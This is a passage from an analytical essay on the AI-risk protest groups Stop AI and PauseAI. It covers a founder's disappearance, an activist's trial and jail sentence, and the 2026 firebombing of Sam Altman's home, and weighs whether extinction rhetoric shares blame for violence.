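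Nobody has established how dangerous Kirchner was. On a recording of police radio, an officer or dispatcher said he might have bought weapons, and the police later said callers had reported a threat to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices. In a more cautious statement the next day, Stop AI said it feared that he might get a weapon but had not believed that he had one or could get one, and that it knew of no specific threat. City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, wrote that he had wanted the group's money to buy a weapon. The group's statement does not include this claim, and Hall said only that he had worried about what the money might be for. Morgan traces the lockdown to a call from a member of Stop AI. If that is right, the police warning and the group's statement may reflect the same worry and not be independent evidence.

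A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he had missed the hearing, not because of the alleged assault or threats. Kirchner, 27, was still missing in April 2026. As Kaufmyn's trial began, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that nobody in the group had seen him since he vanished. At a press conference that morning, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch. None of these reports connects him with an attack on anyone who works for an AI company.

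### Kaufmyn's trial and sentence

Weiss-Blatt gives 20 October 2025 as the first day of the jury trial, which seems to be wrong. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reported that the hearing on 21 November ended in a postponement to 5 December, and KQED then reported another postponement, to 29 January.

In 2026 Kaufmyn became the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. A judge had quashed the subpoena requiring Altman to testify. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. The jury convicted her of all four misdemeanours, the San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June.

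Kaufmyn received a 14-day jail sentence but had to serve only seven days because each day served earns two days' credit, her lawyer explained in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The lawyer also said the judge had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns. Kaufmyn could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service, and she had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

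She began her term on 14 August, aged 69. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. That can be true only if it means serving a sentence, because Reichstadter had already spent at least one night in the county jail in December 2025, after he allegedly broke a court order to keep away from OpenAI.

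### What Weiss-Blatt found

Weiss-Blatt set out her evidence in December 2025 in the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. She credits other reporters with much of the story. Wired reported the lockdown, the SF Standard reported the police search and the warrant, and The Register and the Bay Area Current reported the founders' backgrounds. Her contribution was mainly a record of what the activists had said before they attracted attention.

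Stop AI publicly displayed slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All" and "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die" on banners and event pages. These are frightening, but they don't threaten anyone. City Journal reported a more disturbing example, a protest where someone dressed as a robot with OpenAI's logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head.

Her most serious item is a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter said that if people treated AGI developers with precautions proportionate to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". She published a screenshot of it in her Techdirt review of 2024, long before Kirchner disappeared. The sentence is conditional and doesn't tell anyone to act, but it presents killing developers as a reasonable precaution, which is very hard to reconcile with a commitment to non-violence.

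City Journal reported Kirchner's podcast remarks before Weiss-Blatt did, in an article that also names her among the earlier critics of Stop AI. In October 2024, Kirchner told the podcast *For Humanity* that activists didn't care about their criminal records because everyone might soon be dead. The podcast's advertisement for the episode quoted him as saying that he was willing to die for the cause and hoped a prosecutor would charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. City Journal called the podcast "recent", although it was more than a year old, while Weiss-Blatt gave the date and episode number.

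She also reported that the host, John Sherman, had deleted the episode after the disappearance, along with a documentary he had made with Stop AI. She had kept copies of both, which makes her quotations easier to check. The deletions don't prove much. Sherman may have been embarrassed or unwilling to keep promoting a man the police were looking for, and he publicly begged Kirchner not to use violence. Weiss-Blatt also found a press release for the morning of 21 November, in which Kirchner compared letting OpenAI continue to letting it murder people he loved. He was due to speak outside the courthouse at 8 a.m., about four hours after he announced that he had left the group.

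She writes in her introduction that Kirchner thought almost any action he took was justifiable, which is more than this material supports. In the remarks she quotes, he is willing to be arrested or to die and wants to see executives prosecuted, but he doesn't talk about hurting them. Reichstadter made the remark about bullets, and none of the reports accuses him of violence. Someone searching the group's 2024 statements for a dangerous person would probably have wrongly picked Reichstadter.

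In early December 2024, Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter, "Is the StopAI movement creating the next Unabomber?" The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, killed three people with home-made bombs in a long campaign against industrial society. Her screenshot showed Kirchner with the words "Getting arrested is nothing if we're all gonna die". In her review of the year, she wrote that some activists were entertaining the idea of killing AI developers. She acknowledged that PauseAI and Stop AI both had rules against violence, but asked for stronger condemnation because she said the recent murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive had shown that one person was enough to carry out such an attack.

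### The comparison with cults

The same review compared the activists to members of doomsday cults, for whom the stress of expecting the apocalypse makes it harder to cope with anything else. Her 2025 article added an explanation from *The Rationality Trap*, an essay about why the rationalist community has produced so many cults. Rationalists are a loose network, centred on the Bay Area, that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. *The Rationality Trap* blames "apocalyptic consequentialism". Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so if they believe the world is about to end, a small chance of preventing that can seem to outweigh almost any harm. Urgency makes this worse by leaving no time to look for mistakes in the argument.

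Some of what Hall reports fits this explanation, particularly Kirchner's complaint that peaceful protest was too slow. The alleged assault fits less well. Kirchner reportedly hit a colleague over money, hours after a quarrel about wording, and such disputes also turn violent in organisations that have no position on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Kaufmyn told Morgan that Kirchner had seemed "really depressed". Friends said he was consumed by the fear that AI would kill his sister, so his beliefs about AI may have contributed to his distress without giving him a justification for violence.

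As an example of where such reasoning leads, Weiss-Blatt cites the Zizians, a group with rationalist roots that she calls a "murder cult". City Journal, which was at least as alarmed about Kirchner as she was, considers them a different kind of case. It blames them for a series of killings that began with an 80-year-old Bay Area landlord and ended in a gunfight with border agents in Vermont. Their leader reportedly thought AI was the most important problem in the world, but the magazine attributes the killings to petty grievances or psychosis and sees no direct connection with activism. It is also doubtful how far an essay about rationalists applies to Stop AI. The group explained its blockades on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, but according to one of Weiss-Blatt's footnotes, it called the man who runs the site a "pro-extinction murderer".

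Descriptions of cults usually include a leader whom members can't challenge, control over members' money and friendships, and barriers to leaving. Stop AI has little of this. Its members elected a new leader while a founder was still a member, refused that founder the money he demanded and then expelled him. Reichstadter left after disputes and later stood beside his old colleagues on the steps of City Hall. By April 2026 the group had five co-leaders. Kaufmyn, who had taught at a city college for more than 40 years, took Morgan to an immigration protest that had nothing to do with Stop AI.

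Stop AI resembles a cult more closely in how much its core members gave up. Most of them had once lived together in a house in West Oakland. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami, and Kirchner had spent four months in a homeless shelter. Living like that among people who all expect to die soon could make it hard to keep a sense of proportion, even without a controlling leader. This is a reason to worry about the members' health, but calling the group a cult implies much more than that.

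### Stop AI's response

Stop AI says on its website that non-violent resistance is "the only answer", and the group acted on this when Kirchner allegedly turned violent. It expelled him, reported him to the police, warned the companies it was trying to close down and named him publicly. City Journal credited the group for this, arguing that nearly everything needed to produce an assassin was present except friends who would look the other way.

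The public statement ended clumsily, with a message to Kirchner and the words "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the forum post thought this was inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were worried he might attack them.

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser and adviser to the group, was more self-critical. He wrote that he felt responsible for not realising that Kirchner could "act out to this extent". On X he said that an early activist had had a mental health crisis, and he told others to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. He came closer than anyone else in the group to agreeing with Weiss-Blatt. Ellen evidently thought that such short deadlines were harming people, though he did not say that they had caused the assault.

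The group also changed its message. Kaufmyn told Morgan that it now talked about surveillance, weapons and lost jobs as well, because it didn't want the message "to be all doom". Its last public event of 2025 was a "Vigil for Humanity" at City Hall, where members prayed for the people who work at AI companies. Activists from Extinction Rebellion began mentoring members on how to look after one another.

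Hall had started this change before the alleged assault, so it was not only a response to it. He believes the change was one reason for the falling-out, because it made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". If he is right, the quarrel began while the group was toning down the language that Weiss-Blatt objected to. The change was incomplete. Before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher whose non-profit is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, told supporters that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

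### Was her warning right?

Weiss-Blatt deserves credit for identifying this group, and even this man, almost a year before the lockdown. But the record so far consists of an alleged assault on a fellow activist, a second-hand remark about non-violence and unconfirmed reports of threats. These are serious, but far less so than the Unabomber's bombings.

On the morning Kirchner disappeared, Kaufmyn told reporters that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that. Her own response was to sit in front of a locked door, and she later went to jail for it. About 20 Stop AI members and volunteers heard the same message and only one of them allegedly turned to violence, so the belief is clearly not enough to make someone violent. It could still push a person who is already in trouble toward violence,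 and Ellen's reaction suggests that people close to Kirchner took this possibility seriously. The case is a good argument for groups like Stop AI to drop their countdowns and watch for members who are struggling.

Kirchner's case is much weaker evidence about the rest of the movement. Weiss-Blatt herself separates Stop AI from PauseAI in a footnote, which refers readers to a guide in which Transformer calls Stop AI the most radical of the protest groups. PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign a commitment to non-violence and to obeying the law. It also checks the signs at its protests and rejects any that might suggest violence, including pictures of blood. But Weiss-Blatt blames "doomer rhetoric" in general in her headline, and PauseAI also warns that AI could kill everyone. If the danger lies in the belief itself, these rules may not prevent violence. Kirchner's case can't settle whether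 it does, because he had been involved with PauseAI before he helped to found Stop AI.

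## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the question of blame

Less than five months after the lockdown at OpenAI's offices, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The attack, before dawn on 10 April 2026, set fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurt nobody. About an hour and a half later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He belonged to neither PauseAI nor Stop AI, but he had posted in both groups' online forums.

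### The case against Moreno-Gama

*Criminal Complaint*, an affidavit by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), gives the time of the first attack as 3:37 a.m. At about 5 a.m., according to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama hit the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document on him.

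In the first part, "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. That day Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college.

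He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that covers firebombs in federal law. The state charges are more serious. The San Francisco District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026) lists two counts of attempted murder, arson and other offences, and alleges that he travelled from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

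The prosecution and defence disagree about the accused man's state of mind. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, describing him as a young man with autism and a history of mental illness who was in an "acute mental health crisis". The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of this and that the accused understood "what he believed his mission to be". By July the defence was citing acute psychosis. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that his diagnosis qualified him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment, but his lawyers were not seeking it at that stage. The judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

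Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a search for a young woman who called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the report does not link her to either protest group.

### His contact with the two groups

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators thought one was ambiguous and gave him a warning. He had no role in the organisation, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, but stopped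 when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, and his tone hardened over time. On 3 December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone urging people to join a march could have written the same line, though it looks ominous now. PauseAI did not identify the message that led to his warning.

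His contact with Stop AI was briefer. Several months before the attack, he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" In a post on X that Goldman quoted, the group said he got a firm "yes" and never posted in the forum again.

Moreno-Gama seems to have made more explicit remarks elsewhere. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, an opinion article by Wes Martin, relays a Wall Street Journal report that he had raised the idea of "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs" while chatting online. The phrase alludes to Luigi Mangione, the alleged killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. In a podcast interview, however, Moreno-Gama had said that people needed to exhaust all peaceful means before considering violence.

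### Weiss-Blatt's argument and the replies

After the attack, some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Weiss-Blatt made a more careful version of this argument to Goldman in the Fortune article on the two groups. She pointed to *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a 2024 documentary in which the podcaster John Sherman interviews Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" and, in Weiss-Blatt's account, urges activists to grasp how little time may be left. "She's never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom," Weiss-Blatt said.

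Weiss-Blatt argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers looking for a purpose, even when nobody calls for violence. She said nobody should be surprised if someone goes to extremes when people like Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She asked how long the people "fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. This charge covers both groups, unlike her complaint about donors.

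Elmore was on her way to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Goldman that she felt "smeared" by the connection. Her organisation vets volunteers, controls its messages tightly and prohibits violence, and she pointed out that Moreno-Gama had posted on the global PauseAI server, not in the channels PauseAI US uses to organise. He had gone no further in the process for new volunteers. These facts answer a claim that PauseAI US recruited or directed him, but Weiss-Blatt's claim is about what he might have absorbed from the movement's public language. Vetting volunteers doesn't affect people who only read or watch.

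Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made non-violent organising more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI likewise argued that without peaceful movements, isolated, desperate people would have nobody urging restraint.

Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on protest groups simply for existing, and cited the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after their complaints went unheard. But in AFP's *'Existential risk'* (2026) he also said that "lone wolves" was an inaccurate name for such attackers, because they are embedded in a "digital ecosystem". His position therefore gives some support to both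 sides.

Weiss-Blatt's argument can be set out in three premises:

1. Warnings that AI will soon kill everyone helped to cause Moreno-Gama's attack.
2. The people who issued those warnings could have foreseen that someone would react with violence.
3. People who can foresee such a reaction share responsibility for it, even if they never call for violence.

### Did the rhetoric cause the attack?

The evidence that ideas about existential risk played some causal role is much stronger here than in Sam Kirchner's case. If the affidavit is accurate, Moreno-Gama carried an explanation of the attack, with extinction as a main subject. According to RealClearMarkets, he had once enjoyed using ChatGPT to cheat on homework and became a "crusader" after reading Yudkowsky and other critics. Weiss-Blatt told AFP that existential risk, rather than fears about jobs or the environment, had radicalised him,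 and the available evidence supports her on this.

It is harder to say how much the ideas contributed. If he was psychotic and had never heard of AI risk, he might have fixed on some other threat, or he might have stayed at home. If Jenkins is right that he was lucid, his beliefs explain more of the attack. Weiss-Blatt's phrase "the most vulnerable" allows for both illness and ideology. The two often mix, so even a verdict on his sanity would not necessarily show how much the ideas mattered.

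To justify a firebomb, Moreno-Gama also had to believe that killing Altman would reduce the danger of extinction. That is a strange conclusion to draw from the movement's own account of the problem, because campaigners usually say that the companies are in a race none of them can leave on its own, in which case a rival would carry on. He seems to have got the idea that killing an executive is an effective form of protest from Mangione. He found it "interesting" that many people could excuse the killing, which they could do without believing anything about AI.

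Other attacks happened without any talk of extinction. On 6 April someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Ending the extinction warnings would probably not end violence over AI, though it might have prevented the attack on Altman's home.

Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, in *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), treat opinion and action as two separate pyramids because most people with radical ideas never act on them, and some people who act hold few radical ideas. Warnings about AI could still contribute to violence, because a message that reaches millions of people needs to push only one of them to violence.

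### Could the campaigners have foreseen it?

The activist groups could have foreseen violence in a general sense. Weiss-Blatt had been warning of it since late 2024, and the lockdown in November 2025 made the possibility hard to ignore. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after the attack, comes close to conceding the point. It describes people who fear the consequences of inaction and have lost faith in democracy, and acknowledges that "at its worst" this can end in violence.

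Nobody appears to have had all the clues that pointed to Moreno-Gama as an attacker, though RealClearMarkets calls the seeds of his radicalisation "visible to anyone paying attention". PauseAI's moderators had 34 messages from him, one of them ambiguous, and Stop AI had one question from him about its rules. The talk of "Luigi'ing" executives was in chats that Martin doesn't identify, and Moreno-Gama published his attacks on Altman's character on his own Substack.

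Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in *Bombing Alone* (2014) and found that other people generally knew about the person's grievance, ideology or intention before the attack. Many attackers also had observable contact with a wider movement. These findings fit Moreno-Gama well and suggest that activists' forums are a sensible place to look for warning signs. But the study covered only people who had already turned to terrorism, so a moderator can't use it to estimate how many of those who ask a worrying question are dangerous.

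The exchange on Stop AI's forum shows a weakness in simply banning talk of violence. The answer was correct and kept advocacy of violence out of the group, but Moreno-Gama then left, and nobody there could argue with him or notice if he got worse. A moderator could have asked him privately why he wanted to know, though it is unknown whether he would have answered.

### Does foreseeing violence make someone responsible?

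Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Elmore's sign comes nowhere near meeting that test. But Weiss-Blatt is making a moral claim, and people can be blameworthy for things they have a legal right to say.

Even so, foreseeability alone seems too broad a standard. Opponents of abortion who call it murder could foresee that somebody might attack a doctor, and in 2009 Scott Roeder shot dead George Tiller, who ran an abortion clinic in Kansas. Many people would say that campaigners should choose their words more carefully after that, but fewer would say that someone who sincerely believes abortion is killing must stop saying so. Requiring silence would let the most violent members of any audience decide what everyone else was allowed to discuss.

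A better standard is that speakers who can foresee violence should take reasonable care to prevent it. They should not state more certainty than they have, present particular people as legitimate targets or leave listeners thinking that nothing peaceful can work. By this standard, Guido Reichstadter's 2024 remark about bullets was indefensible. PauseAI does fairly well, since it moderates its server, forbids violence and tells people a treaty is achievable. The claim "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" is harder to judge, because it names no enemy and suggests no crime but presents a disputed forecast as fact.

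How much care is reasonable also depends on how likely extinction is. Weiss-Blatt's argument about violence therefore relies on her claim that the alarm is out of proportion, and the attack is not evidence for that claim.

### Executives who speak of extinction

A test of the argument is whether its supporters would also apply it to the AI companies. PauseAI quotes Altman's "lights out" remark about AI. According to RealClearMarkets, Moreno-Gama's manifesto used Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and cited his estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Martin also writes that the FBI had not released the manifesto, so he may be describing the Substack posts. He says that Amodei bears no responsibility, and recommends "dialing down the doomer rhetoric".

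That looks like a double standard. An extinction warning from the head of an AI company is, if anything, more persuasive than one from a protester, because he knows the technology and has a commercial reason to be reassuring. Altman still called the fear of AI justified after the attack, according to eWeek. If warning of extinction is enough to make someone responsible for the attack, he and Amodei are responsible too.

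AI executives who warn of the danger usually add that their own company is trying to manage it, whereas activists tell their audience that the company is the danger. This gives a frightened listener who believes the activists someone to be angry at. But an executive who says his product might kill everyone and keeps building it does the same, perhaps without meaning to.

Weiss-Blatt is more consistent than Martin, since she also criticises Altman and others at AI companies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised only the activists. He wrote on X that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" was out of control and always had the potential to cause violence.

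### Do peaceful movements feed violence or divert it?

Sizemore's claim that organising gives people an alternative to violence is plausible, but Moreno-Gama is poor evidence for it. He had access to PauseAI's server for two years but never joined its campaigns. PauseAI can reply that he never really entered the movement, so its peaceful habits had no chance to affect him. The claim is also hard to test, because nobody can count the people who would have turned violent without a protest to go to.

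Research on other movements gives mixed support. *Unwanted Children* (1986), Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow's study of Italian protest between 1966 and 1973, found that violence was present early on but became more prominent as mass participation declined and smaller groups competed with one another. This suggests that a large, open movement is safer than a shrinking one whose remaining members are the most committed. Stop AI, with its few full-time members, resembles the second kind more than PauseAI does.

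Campaigners also have a practical argument for anyone who thinks peaceful methods are too slow. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that non-violent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Most of these campaigns sought to bring down governments or end occupations. The figures may not apply to a campaign for an AI treaty, but they are still more useful to a despairing activist than another reminder of the rules.

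### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

Activists disagree about how harshly to speak of people who work at AI companies. After the attack, PauseAI wrote that it rejected personal attacks as unethical and would do so even if they helped its cause. In their fundraising appeal, da Rui and Fournes described PauseAI US as a separate organization with different leadership and a different approach. Later in 2026, PauseAI told supporters by email that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US.

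PauseAI's stated reason was that activists should criticise harmful actions without attacking anyone's character. It considered such attacks incompatible with its commitment to non-violence, both in principle and in their results, and said that a broad movement could not rely on shaming people it hoped to win over. This is an odd turn for Elmore, who had expelled Stop AI's founders over their plans to break the law. The quarrel is about what she says, as she has kept to lawful protest throughout.

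Elmore holds that it is wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them or to have friends with a stake in what they are doing, and that this criticism cannot be made politely. She thinks people easily ignore polite objections, and that a confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She has also called for something like the Nuremberg trials for those who built dangerous AI. Critics took this as a threat, since those trials applied new laws to past acts and ended in executions. Her defenders replied that civilised countries hold trials instead of taking revenge.

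Many people who disliked her manner also thought PauseAI's reasoning was bad. They argued that calling someone dishonest or reckless is not violence, and that a movement has to judge character to decide whom to trust. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, defended many of her judgements as sound given her premises, but thought she sometimes condemned people without enough argument. One AI safety advocate complained that she had compared him to a defender of slavery. Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's position he would be desperate to cut the connection, though he did not endorse every reason it gave.

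Money may have played a part. Some participants said that large funders disliked PauseAI US and that PauseAI was losing support because of the shared name. One said the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to fund advocacy or anything it thought resembled a call for violence, under a very broad definition. If that is true, a donor Weiss-Blatt blames for the panic was trying to restrain the movement's language, at least by 2026.

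Elmore's supporters also hope that a harsher group will make a moderate one look reasonable. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, provides some support for this. In its experiments, one faction's radical tactics made people more favourable to a moderate faction. The effect depends on people seeing a contrast between the two, which is difficult when both are called PauseAI. Some volunteers said they had hesitated to join PauseAI because they assumed it agreed with Elmore.
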